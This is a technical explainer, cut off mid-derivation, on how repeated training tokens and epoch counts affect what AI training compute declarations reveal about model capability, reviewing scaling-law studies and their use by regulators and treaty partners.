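# Unique and repeated training tokens in declarations of AI training compute

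## What does a compute figure count when data is repeated?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. One NVIDIA A100, a processor built for AI work, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). In a compute declaration, a developer or a state reports a model's total to a regulator, a treaty partner or the public.

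Regulators use total training compute to sort models. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and the provider must then evaluate the model, report serious incidents and meet cybersecurity standards. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) justify the measure on the grounds that compute combines model size and the number of training examples into one number that providers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission also calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for capabilities. Heim and Koessler similarly defend compute thresholds as an initial filter. They argue that a high figure should trigger closer scrutiny, and that the results should determine which safety measures the developer must take.

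A treaty partner may be unable to test a rival state's model, because the rival need not hand it over. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and their verification. Four of them set numerical limits, with outright bans starting between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. Another scheme, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), relies on "workload declarations", in which a state explains how it produced a given model or output.

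Compute declarations are based on the idea that more compute makes a more capable model. Repeated data weakens this relationship, because a pass over text the model has already processed uses as much compute as a pass over new text but usually improves the model less. Two models with the same declared compute can therefore differ in capability.

### Tokens, epochs and loss

A language model consists mainly of parameters (N), which are numbers adjusted during training. Before training, software splits the text into tokens, usually words or parts of words. The model takes in a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training program then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and moves on to the next stretch.

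Training tokens can be counted in two ways. Unique tokens (U) are the tokens in the training set, each counted once. Their number depends on how the developer removed duplicates. Tokens seen (D) are all the tokens the model processed, including repeats. An epoch is one full pass over the training set, so after R epochs, D = R × U.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average, over many tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 for that token and a probability of one eighth gives 2.08, so lower is better. Held-out loss is the same average on text that the developer kept out of training. When data is repeated, a model can memorise its training text and score well on it while getting no better, or even worse, at predicting other text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language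 Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) reports held-out loss for this reason.

### Why a repeat costs as much as new text

The standard estimate of training compute comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. To process one token, the computer uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. This is the forward pass, which produces the prediction. The backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter, costs about twice as much, or 4N. The sum is 6N operations per token, and over a whole training run

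C ≈ 6ND

The estimate leaves out some computation that grows with the length of text the model processes at once. That computation was a small share of the total in the models Kaplan and colleagues studied.

In this arithmetic, D has to count every token seen in training, including repeats, because the computer performs the same multiplications the fourth time it processes an encyclopedia article as the first. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) gives compute as 6N(D + D′), where D counts only fresh tokens and D′ counts repeated or paraphrased ones. Each token adds the same amount of compute in either case.

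The letter D means different things in different papers. Kaplan and colleagues use it for the size of the data set, and calculate compute from the number of training steps and the number of tokens in each step. Their standard run had 250,000 steps of 512 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long, or about 131 billion tokens in total. The full training set held about 22 billion. A standard run on it therefore made nearly six passes, and using the size of the data set as D in 6ND would understate the compute by a factor of almost six.

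### From compute to loss

An outsider who has only a compute figure needs a way to estimate a model's ability from the number of operations used to train it. The first step is a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from parameters, data and compute. Researchers train many small models, fit a curve to the results and extend it to larger runs.

The best-known example is the Chinchilla law, which takes its name from a 70-billion-parameter model. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the formula

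L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Language is partly unpredictable, so no amount of training brings the loss below E. The term A/N^α is the loss added by having too few parameters, and it shrinks as N grows. The term B/D^β is the loss added by having too little training data, and it shrinks as D grows. The five constants (E, A, B, α and β) come from the fit.

The constants first published were off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a graph in the original paper and found that the published formula did not describe them. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding of the exponents had added a further error. Their corrected version is

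L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Some of these values are imprecise. The standard error on B, for example, is more than half of B. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the formula's errors also grew as the gap in compute widened between the runs used to fit it and the runs to be predicted.

Hoffmann and colleagues state that all the training runs in their analysis covered less than one epoch. The number of tokens seen therefore equaled the number of unique tokens, so the fit cannot be used to tell which of the two lowers the loss. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) write in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that the law assumes every token is unique, an assumption that training for several epochs violates.

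The Chinchilla model itself did not meet the condition. Its training made 3.4 passes over Wikipedia and 1.24 over MassiveWeb, a collection of web pages that supplied 45% of its tokens, but less than one full pass over its books, news and code. These proportions imply that about 9% of its 1.4 trillion training tokens were repeats. Repeating some sources but not others is called partial repetition, and a single epoch count for the whole run describes it poorly.

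To apply the law to a compute figure C alone, the outsider must estimate the parameter count N and the number of tokens seen D. The usual guess is that the developer got the lowest loss possible with that compute, which requires about 20 tokens per parameter according to the fit by Besiroglu and colleagues. A declaration of 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP then implies 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens seen, and the formula gives a loss of 2.13.

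### One figure, many training runs

Even if the guess about N and D is right, the declared total fits any pair of unique tokens and epochs whose product is 200 billion. The table below lists four such pairs. The last two columns give the results of the corrected Chinchilla formula, first using all tokens seen, including repeats, as the data term, and then using only unique tokens.

| Unique tokens (U) | Epochs (R) | Tokens seen (D) | Compute (FLOP) | Loss if repeats equal new text | Loss if repeats teach nothing |
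|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion | 1 | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| 50 billion | 4 | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 2.13 | 2.23 |
| 20 billion | 10 | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 2.13 | 2.33 |
| 5 billion | 40 | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 2.13 | 2.57 |

If the formula is right for fresh data and repetition does no harm, the true loss lies between the values in the last two columns. The gap is easier to judge as effective compute, which is the compute of a one-epoch run with the same number of parameters and the same predicted loss. For the 40-epoch run, effective compute could be as high as the declared 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP or as low as 3 × 10^20 FLOP, the compute used in a single pass over 5 billion tokens. The declared run counts as large because it is above the draft treaty's monitoring line of 10^22 FLOP, but the model might be no better than one from a run far below that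 line.

Repeated tokens seem to lose little of their training value over a few passes. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model of 8.7 billion parameters on 178 billion unique tokens once, and another of the same size on 44 billion unique tokens four times. Both runs used about 9.3 × 10^21 FLOP, and the second finished with a held-out loss only 0.5% higher.

The table also overstates how much an outsider can infer, because it assumes the parameter count N is known. The same 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP could train a model with 5 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, counting repeats, and those tokens would have their own possible splits between unique and repeated.

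### From loss to performance on tasks

A regulator or a rival state cares about what a model can do, and loss is only a stand-in for that. The second step is to relate loss to scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) rely on an earlier finding that models with the same loss have the same capabilities, even if their sizes and architectures differ, as long as the training data is fixed. They also cite their own result that as few as 39% of tasks improve reliably with scale. So loss can be a good guide to which of two models is more able overall but little help in predicting when a particular skill will appear.

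Qin and colleagues tested whether repetition changes the relationship between loss and benchmark results. They trained models of 14 to 600 million parameters on fresh, repeated and paraphrased text, then plotted held-out loss against average results on two groups of benchmarks. They measured loss in bits per byte, which does not depend on how text is split into tokens. All the runs fell on one curve, so a model that reached a given loss through many epochs did about as well as one that reached it on fresh text. If the pattern holds for larger models, repetition matters almost entirely because it changes the loss that a given amount of compute produces, and an outsider who knew the true loss could ignore the epoch count. But the largest of these runs used less than 10^21 FLOP, well below every threshold in the proposals above, and averages can hide differences on single tasks.

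Some researchers predict benchmark scores directly from compute, without predicting loss first. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) argues for this approach because predicting loss from compute and then scores from loss compounds the errors of the two steps. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses several thousand models to estimate the score that only the top 2% exceed at each level of compute. At 10^24 FLOP, this boundary is about 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54% on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark. The boundary fitted to earlier models held up well for later ones on four of six benchmarks, but in mathematics it kept rising.

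A treaty partner can use such a boundary to see what a skilled developer could achieve with a given compute budget. It is much weaker evidence about a particular model, because scores vary widely among models trained with similar compute. A model trained for 40 epochs on a small data set could score far below the boundary, and its FLOP figure would not show this.

Forecasts of benchmark accuracy are rough even when no training data is repeated. In one test, *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) used the early stages of a training run to predict accuracy late in the run. The typical error was between five and six percentage points, whether the predictions were based on compute or loss.

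### Whether the split needs declaring

Whether declarations should include the missing split between unique tokens and epochs depends on how large a discrepancy repetition causes. Some error is not enough to justify including it, since users of compute figures already accept large errors from other sources. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, find that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, partly because models now gain ability from computation when answering. Compared with errors of that size, a several-fold discrepancy from repetition would justify another field on a form, but one of a few per cent hardly would.

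The harm from a mistake also depends on who makes it. Anyone who counts repeated text as fresh will overrate the model. This does little harm if a regulator uses compute only to choose which models to test, because it examines a weaker model more closely than necessary and the tests then correct the overestimate. A state that overrates a rival has no such correction and may speed up its own programme in response. But if it assumes heavy repetition, it will underrate a rival that trained only on fresh text.

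## How quickly does a repeated token lose its value?

Anyone using a compute figure needs to know how fast repeated tokens lose value. Otherwise they may overrate a model trained on repeated text or underrate one trained on fresh text. The usual starting point is a law that Muennighoff and colleagues published in 2023 and republished in a journal in 2025 with the same constants. Researchers have since revised the law, mostly in 2026, but people still repeat two rules of thumb from it: four epochs are almost as good as fresh data, and worthwhile gains end at around sixteen.

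The law keeps the form of the Chinchilla formula but replaces the number of tokens seen with effective data (D′), the amount of fresh text that would give the same loss.

### From a constant loss per repeat to a formula

The derivation assumes that each pass over the same text is worth a fixed fraction less than the pass before it. Call that fraction δ. The first pass over U unique tokens is worth U, the second (1 − δ)U, the third (1 − δ)²U, and so on. After R epochs the total is

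D′ = U + (1 − δ)U + (1 − δ)²U + … + (1 − δ)^(R−1)U

This is a geometric series, and its sum is

D′ = U + U · ((1 − δ)/δ) · (1 − (1 − δ)^(R−1))

As the number of epochs grows, the last bracket approaches 1, so the repeats together can never be worth more than U multiplied by (1 − δ)/δ. Muennighoff and colleagues call this multiplier R*. When δ is small, 1 − δ is close to e^(−1/R*), and the sum becomes

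D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−(R−1)/R*))

With one epoch, the bracket is zero and D′ equals U, which gives the ordinary Chinchilla formula. With a few epochs, D′ is only slightly less than R × U. As the number of epochs grows very large, D′ levels off at U × (1 + R*).

In the paper's small example, the training set is one unit of text and each pass is worth 25% less than the one before. Five passes are then worth 1, 0.75, 0.56, 0.42 and 0.32 units, or 3.05 units in total, although they use as much compute as five fresh units. R* is 3, so the text can never be worth more than 4 units, however many passes the developer makes. The exponential version of the formula gives 3.21 instead of 3.05, because it is a close approximation only when the drop per pass is small. This hardly affects the model's predicted loss, since the law raises D′ to the power 0.353, which reduces the difference between the two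 results to 1.8%.

The fitted R* for real language models was 15.4, so each repetition of a token is worth about 6% less than the one before. (The paper's main text gives the loss per repetition as roughly 1 − 1/R*, which would be 94%, but the derivation in its appendix gives about 1/R*.) Four epochs are then worth 3.7 times the unique data, sixteen epochs 10.6 times and forty epochs 15.2 times, with a ceiling of 16.4 times. Repeating 50 billion unique tokens could therefore never be worth more than a single pass over about 820 billion unique tokens, but every epoch would still add to the compute total.

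### Surplus parameters

The Chinchilla formula has a related flaw in how it treats model size. It has separate terms for parameters and data, so going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters lowers the predicted loss by the same amount whether the training set holds a billion tokens or just one. But the larger model could learn nothing more from a single token than the smaller one.

Muennighoff and colleagues therefore gave surplus parameters a declining value as well. Let N₀ be the best number of parameters for one pass over the unique tokens, which in their fit is 0.051 × U, or about one parameter for every 20 tokens. If a model has more parameters than N₀, its effective size is

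N′ = N₀ + N₀·R*_N·(1 − e^(−(N/N₀ − 1)/R*_N))

The fitted value of R*_N was 5.3, so a model's effective size cannot exceed 6.3 times N₀. The complete law is

L = 1.87 + 521/N′^0.353 + 1488/D′^0.353

Its constants differ from those of the corrected Chinchilla formula because they come from a different data set, a cleaned collection of web pages called C4.

Repetition affects both terms, because N₀ depends on the number of unique tokens. For 178 billion unique tokens, N₀ is about 9 billion, so a model with 8.7 billion parameters has no surplus parameters. For 44 billion unique tokens, N₀ is 2.2 billion, and the same model counts as having 7.2 billion parameters. Using the paper's R* = 15.4 without adjusting the parameter count will underestimate how much repetition hurts performance.

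### The experiments

Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with between 10 million and 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens including repeats and for up to 1,500 epochs. All the models had the architecture of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. They trained most of the models on C4 and others on OSCAR, a less thoroughly filtered collection of web text. They always repeated the whole training set and reshuffled it after each pass. They also made each smaller training set a subset of the larger ones, so that differences in loss would depend more on the amount of text than on which text was chosen.

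One group of experiments kept model size and the number of tokens seen fixed at each of three compute budgets, and trained for 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 14 or 44 epochs. All eight runs at a given budget would have produced the same compute declaration. Loss rose as the share of unique data fell, but slowly at first. At the largest budget, the losses of the two 8.7-billion-parameter models described earlier, trained for one and four epochs, differed by 0.5%. The full law predicts a gap of about 0.7% for this pair. Using D′ but counting all 8.7 billion parameters at full value would give a gap of only about 0.2%.

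The other group held the unique data constant, at 100 million, 400 million or 1.5 billion tokens, and varied model size and epochs. A single pass left much of the text's value unused. For 100 million tokens, the best one-epoch model according to the Chinchilla formula has about 7 million parameters, and it reached a loss of 8.10. The lowest loss with the same data was 3.72, from a run with some 20 to 60 times as many parameters and epochs. For 1.5 billion tokens, the two losses were 4.36 and 2.86.

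In the fit, R* is larger than R*_N, meaning that surplus parameters lose their value faster than repeated tokens. Under the fitted law, most extra compute should therefore go into more epochs rather than a bigger model. Muennighoff and colleagues tested this with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10^21 FLOP. A model with 6.3 billion parameters trained for 9.7 epochs reached a loss of 2.359, lower than the 2.376 reached by a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for 7.1 epochs.

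They then applied the law to Galactica, a science model with 120 billion parameters trained for 4.25 epochs on 106 billion unique tokens. They calculated that a model a third of the size, trained for 12.75 epochs, would have been better with practically the same total compute.

### Where "four" and "sixteen" come from

The figure of four epochs was measured in the fixed-compute runs, where losses at one and four epochs were nearly equal at all three budgets.

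The figure of sixteen epochs comes from the fitted curve, where R* is about 15 repeats after the first pass. By then the repeated tokens have been worth, on average, 63% as much as fresh ones, and another pass is worth about 37% as much as a pass over fresh tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues loosely call R* a "half-life", but the value of a pass falls to half earlier, after about 11 repeats. None of the fixed-compute runs had sixteen epochs, since the series jumped from 14 to 44. The sixteen-epoch mark appears in a graph that extends the fitted law to longer training.

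Improvement can therefore continue past 16 epochs. In one test with 100 million unique tokens, a model with 146 million parameters did best at 59 epochs, and the optimum was the same after the researchers removed further duplicates from the text. By the formula, another pass at 40 epochs is still worth about 8% as much as fresh data, although the paper labels repetition worthless at that point. A developer with spare compute and no more text might well accept that return, so a high epoch count is not in itself evidence of a mistake or of an attempt to inflate the compute figure.

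### Performance on tasks

Muennighoff and colleagues also tested the models on 19 language tasks, including science questions, common-sense reasoning and summaries of news articles. They rescaled the scores so that random guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 100. The table shows the average scores for models trained on C4.

| Model | Compute (FLOP) | 1 epoch | 4 epochs | 7 epochs | 14 epochs | 44 epochs |
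|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 billion parameters | 9.3 × 10^20 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 19.7 | 19.2 | 14.1 |
| 4.2 billion parameters | 2.1 × 10^21 | 22.1 | 22.8 | 21.6 | 20.6 | 15.2 |
| 8.7 billion parameters | 9.3 × 10^21 | 26.2 | 26.8 | 23.5 | 22.4 | 18.3 |

Up to four epochs, the differences in score are within the noise. At 44 epochs, the average score is about 30% lower at every model size. The largest model then scores 18.3, less than the smallest model scores after a single epoch, despite using ten times as much compute. The same happens on OSCAR, where the largest model scores 15.9 after 44 epochs and the smallest scores 19.4 after one. This is more informative for a treaty partner than a small percentage difference in loss, because it shows that with heavy repetition, a model trained with more compute can score lower than one trained with less.

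The values in between are less certain. The averages for the two smaller sizes come from five models each, but those for the largest come from only one. About two thirds of the largest model's drop between four and seven epochs is due to a single 56-question test, on which its scores varied widely between runs. The four-epoch result was also less clear on OSCAR, where the smallest models' score fell from 19.4 to 18.2.

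The same tests showed that Python code could replace up to half of the training text without lowering the average. Muennighoff and colleagues suggested doubling a data set with code and then repeating it for four epochs, which they expected to be as good as having eight times as much unique data.

### Loss that rises

Under the law, more repetition brings smaller and smaller gains but never raises the loss. But in the 44-epoch runs, loss began to rise partway through training, and the law substantially underestimates the final loss. With 100 million unique tokens, the loss of several models rose at around 200 epochs and later fell again, a pattern known as double descent. Muennighoff and colleagues removed most such runs before fitting the law, because no choice of constants could reproduce them.

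They tried a version in which loss can rise, by letting the exponents shrink as repetition increases, and fitted it to 296 runs, including runs in which repetition was harmful. Its predictions were worse where it mattered because it made the returns from repetition decline too slowly. They chose the simpler law because a developer who sees loss rising can stop training or choose a smaller model. They also expected better regularisation (techniques that discourage a model from memorising its training text) to prevent the rise.

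Under the law, a model trained for many epochs is always at least as good as one trained once on the same text. This is a reasonable simplification for someone planning a training run, but it is riskier for someone reading a declaration, because the declared total includes any compute the developer spent after the model had stopped improving. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that the model trained for many epochs was worse in about a quarter of the repeated runs for which they had such a comparison. Several laws from 2026 add a penalty for overfitting to allow for this.

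The law also applies only when the entire training set is repeated. Muennighoff and colleagues note that extending it to partial repetition would require at least one more term, for the fraction of the data repeated, and possibly another for when in training the repeats occur.

### How firm the constants are

The law explained 78% of the variation in loss among the 182 runs used to fit it. The Chinchilla formula, with repeated tokens counted as fresh, explained only 14%. This leaves little doubt that repeated tokens lose value, but the rate is much less certain than a figure as precise as 15.4 makes it seem.

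One weakness of the law is the constants in its underlying Chinchilla formula, which Muennighoff and colleagues took from 54 data points in the earlier study by Hoffmann and colleagues instead of fitting them to their own one-epoch runs. Lovelace and colleagues later checked those constants against 29 one-epoch runs from the 2023 experiments, where repetition could not have caused any error. The formula explained 71% of the variation with the original constants and 99% with new constants fitted to the same runs. For the 8.7-billion-parameter model trained on 25 billion unique tokens, the published law predicts a loss of about 2.23, but the measured loss was 2.376. The 2023 study's graph of predicted and measured losses shifts the predicted curves to match the one-epoch results, so it tests the predicted decline in value but not the overall level of loss.

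When Lovelace and colleagues corrected the base formula, R*_N rose from 5.3 to 3,294, which means that surplus parameters lose almost no value. This reversed the advice on spending compute, which now favours larger models trained for fewer epochs. The recommendation for Galactica is doubtful because it depends on the old constants.

The table below compares several fits. The last two columns follow from each fitted R* and give multiples of the unique data.

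| Runs and base formula | What loses value | R* | Worth of four epochs | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 runs, published law | Repeated tokens and surplus parameters | 15.4 | 3.7 | 16.4 |
| 2023 runs, published base | Repeated tokens only | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| 2023 runs, exact geometric series | Repeated tokens and surplus parameters | 95 | 3.9 | 96 |
| 2023 runs, corrected base | Repeated tokens only | 23.8 | 3.8 | 24.8 |
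| 2023 runs, corrected base | Repeated tokens and surplus parameters | 38.7 | 3.9 | 39.7 |
| New runs by Lovelace and colleagues | Repeated tokens only | 7.8 | 3.5 | 8.8 |

The third row gives the most surprising result, that a repeated token loses only about 1% of its value per pass. This fit uses the geometric series itself instead of the exponential approximation, and it matches the 2023 runs slightly better than the published law, explaining 81% of the variation. Surplus parameters lose value much faster in this fit, which compensates for the slow loss from repetition. The two effects are hard to separate because a developer who cuts the unique data while keeping the model the same size increases both the number of repeats and the parameter surplus.

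Across these fits, four epochs are worth between 2.9 and 3.9 times the unique data, and all but one of the estimates are at least 3.5. Estimates of the ceiling range from 4 to 96 times the unique data. An outsider can therefore have some confidence in correcting for a few epochs but very little in correcting for forty. More long runs would help to locate the ceiling only if their loss levelled off, but loss tends to rise in long runs.

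Treating R* as a single constant may also be wrong. Qin and colleagues found that the law predicts loss better if R* varies with the amount of data and the size of the model. This limits even the four-epoch rule, because all the fixed-compute runs behind it used about 20 tokens per parameter, counting repeats. Chai and Xiong find that four epochs do similarly little harm at that ratio, but in their experiments models tolerated more repetition as they processed more tokens per parameter. An outsider would therefore need the parameter count as well as the epoch count to know whether the rule applies.

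## When does repetition do harm, and why do studies disagree about the limit?

The effective-data law leaves out the rise in held-out loss that heavy repetition can cause. Researchers have placed the start of this rise anywhere from under 4 epochs to nearly 60. Much, but not all, of the spread comes from how each study varied model size and the amount of unique text.

### Overfitting

A model overfits when it learns details of its training text that do not hold for other text. In the first passes over the data, it lowers its training loss mostly by learning general patterns, such as grammar, common facts and how arguments usually proceed. In later passes, it has fewer general patterns left to learn and increasingly memorises incidental details, such as the exact wording of one web page. Training loss keeps falling, but loss on held-out text levels off and then rises. Overfitting is more likely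 with a larger model, which can memorise more, or a smaller data set, which contains less to memorise.

In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) trained models of different sizes for 40 epochs on 100 million tokens of web text. Held-out loss was lowest at the 21st epoch for the model with 11 million parameters and at the 6th epoch for the model with 680 million.

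Xue, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *To Repeat or Not To Repeat*, tested more extreme repetition with T5, a Google model that learns by filling in missing stretches of text. Each model processed about 34 billion tokens, which were either all fresh, 537 million tokens repeated 64 times, or 134 million tokens repeated 256 times. Repetition hurt the larger models more. T5-XL (about 2.8 billion parameters) did worse with 134 million unique tokens than T5-Large (784 million parameters) did with 537 million, even though T5-XL used more compute.

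Xue and colleagues then separated the effect of parameters from that of compute. With compute held constant, repetition did less harm when they halved the number of parameters by using each layer twice, and more harm when they doubled it with a mixture-of-experts design, which holds several versions of some layers and uses only a few of them for each token. When they held the parameters constant and raised the compute up to fourfold, the harm did not clearly increase, so compute alone is a poor guide to overfitting.

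### A penalty for repetition

Lovelace and colleagues added the harm to the Chinchilla formula as a separate term. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens of web text, for up to 16 epochs. They fitted the ordinary formula to the one-epoch runs and used it to predict the others as if every repeated token were fresh. The gap between the measured and the predicted loss was the cost of repetition. It grew with model size and the number of extra passes, and shrank as the amount of unique text increased. Their simplest law is

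L = E + A/N^α + B/(R·U)^β + P·(R − 1)·N/U

The third term counts repeated tokens as if they were new data, and the last term adds a penalty for the repetition. The penalty is proportional to the number of extra epochs (R − 1) and to the parameters per unique token (N/U), so it is zero for a single epoch. The only new constant is P, which came to 0.023 in these runs.

As the number of epochs increases, the data term falls ever more slowly while the penalty keeps rising, so the loss has a minimum. Under the fitted law, with 200 million unique tokens, this minimum is at about 8 epochs for a 250-million-parameter model and about 5 epochs for a 500-million-parameter model.

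This law explained 95% of the variation in loss among the repeated runs, compared with 58% for the effective-data law fitted to the same runs. A version with four constants explained 99%. Its penalty grows with the number of extra epochs to the power 1.7, so each further pass adds a larger penalty than the one before. The penalty laws also did better on the 2023 runs by Muennighoff and colleagues, which were not used to design them.

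A law can fit past runs well and still lead to poor choices for new ones. Lovelace and colleagues therefore also used each law to calculate the best model size and epoch count for a given amount of text and compute, and then trained that model. They compared the results by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The table shows the results for 500 million unique tokens.

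| Compute (FLOP) | Law that chose the run | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10^19 | Chinchilla | 390 million | 8 | 18.95 |
| 1 × 10^19 | Effective data | 550 million | 6 | 18.65 |
| 1 × 10^19 | Penalty | 700 million | 5 | 18.48 |
| 2 × 10^19 | Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| 2 × 10^19 | Effective data | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| 2 × 10^19 | Penalty | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

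The penalty law's recommendations were the best at both budgets, even though its 2.2-billion-parameter model was about twice as large as any used to fit it. The two Chinchilla rows matter more to a reader of declarations, because they show that a developer who followed that formula and doubled the compute on the same text would have ended up with a worse model. The run with 2 × 10^19 FLOP and 10 epochs did worse than even the worst of the three runs with half the compute.

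### What a repeat is worth, and what it costs

Both kinds of law estimate the effect of repetition with a formula that may have the wrong form. Chai and Xiong instead compared, in two ways, each run on repeated data with measured one-epoch runs of the same model size.

The value of repeating answers a developer who has no more text and wonders whether to continue. It compares R epochs with a single epoch on the same text. Let U_eq be the effective data of the repeated run, read from the measured one-epoch losses. The average value of a repeated token is then

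η = (U_eq − U)/(D − U)

An η of 1 means repeats are as good as fresh text, and 0 means they add nothing. In one case, a model with 59 million parameters made two passes over 25 billion tokens and reached the loss that 46.2 billion fresh tokens would have given. The second pass over the 25 billion tokens was therefore worth 21.2 billion fresh ones, which gives an η of 0.85.

The cost of repeating answers an outsider who knows only the compute. It is the excess loss over a model of the same size that saw the same number of tokens, all of them fresh. Chai and Xiong measured it for five model sizes from 23 million to 361 million parameters, with 5 to 300 tokens seen per parameter and up to 16 epochs. In bits per byte, the results followed

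excess loss = 0.0203 · z^1.07, where z = (R − 1)·N/U

The variable z is the same combination that Lovelace and colleagues use in their penalty. Here N includes the embeddings, the table of numbers that represents each token in the vocabulary. The embeddings made up more than half of the smallest model. With N counted this way, the formula needed no further correction for model size, and it explained 96% of the variation among the 113 runs in which the excess was large enough to measure.

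At a given compute and model size, U equals D/R, so z equals R(R − 1)·N/D. The harm therefore rises quickly with R, as shown by the following values from the formula, which ignore the difference that embeddings make.

| Epochs | Excess loss at 20 tokens seen per parameter | Excess loss at 200 tokens seen per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.002 | under 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| 8 | 0.061 | 0.005 |
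| 16 | 0.290 | 0.025 |

One-epoch losses in these experiments were mostly between 1 and 1.2 bits per byte, so at 20 tokens per parameter, four epochs raised the loss by about 1% and sixteen epochs raised it by about 25%.

Chai and Xiong combine value and cost in a critical epoch count, the number of epochs at which η falls to one half. It is roughly

R_c ≈ 2.7 · (D/N)^0.24

The measured count was four to five epochs for runs with up to 20 tokens per parameter and about ten for runs with 300. Model size hardly affected it. Since η is an average over all the repeats, the last pass before this point is already worth less than half.

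This limit and the finding of Muennighoff and colleagues that four epochs are almost as good as fresh data are largely the same result in different units, although this limit looks far stricter. Even fresh text lowers the loss slowly late in training, so a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in data. For the model in the opening example, with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, a 1% higher loss is equivalent to about 30% less data under the corrected Chinchilla formula. A developer may reasonably call that increase in loss negligible, while someone who measures effective data will call the same effect substantial.

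The flat curve also makes η hard to measure. Two runs with different random seeds differ by about 0.002 bits per byte, and a change of that size in the run with 25 billion unique tokens could put η anywhere from 0.63 to 1.12.

### What each study held fixed

Studies also disagree about whether larger models tolerate less repetition. The answer depends on whether the larger model gets more text, because model size affects z only through N/U.

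Chai and Xiong first gave every model the same 1 billion unique tokens, so z grew in proportion to model size. Loss was lowest at 15.3 epochs for the model with 127 million parameters, 7.9 for 252 million, 5.8 for 511 million, 4.1 for 1 billion and 3.6 for 2 billion. Three models with fewer than 60 million parameters showed no clear rise in loss even after 64 epochs.

The large models also got worse faster once they had passed their best point. The loss of the 2-billion-parameter model was 0.96 bits per byte after 4 epochs and 1.55 after 32. The 127-million-parameter model reached 1.02 after 32 epochs on the same text, with about a sixteenth of the compute. Ranking these two 32-epoch runs by declared compute would have put the worse model first. A developer who checked held-out loss would have chosen a shorter run, so this example is little evidence of how often such reversals happen in practice.

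In another set of runs, the unique text grew with the model, at 2.5 tokens per parameter. The best number of epochs for ordinary web text then stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 for models with 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. When Chai and Xiong kept the number of tokens seen at 20 per parameter and repeated part of the text, repetition harmed larger models slightly less, because embeddings make up a smaller share of a large model.

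These designs explain why the two studies from 2023 appear to conflict. The four-epoch comparison by Muennighoff and colleagues used about 20 training tokens per parameter, counting repeats, which makes z about 0.6 and the predicted harm about 0.01 bits per byte. Xue and colleagues trained larger models on the same small data sets, so both z and the harm rose with model size. Both findings can be true, and neither is a general rule about larger models.

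The explanation accounts for the direction of the T5 results but not their size. For T5-Large on the smallest data set, z is about 1,500, but it never went much above 100 in the runs on which the formula is based. The formula would put the excess loss at about 50 bits per byte, which is absurd because a byte has only eight bits. The smaller T5-Base model lost only 2.9 percentage points of accuracy in filling in missing words after the same 256 epochs. At such extremes, an outsider can use z to tell that repetition did harm, but not to calculate how much.

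### Why the value runs out

Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, worked out the limit mathematically for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of its inputs. Their effective reuse rate is the effective data divided by the unique data, D′/U.

The argument compares two sources of error. One arises because training has not yet settled on the best weights, and for a small number of epochs it is proportional to

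log(R·U)/(R·U)

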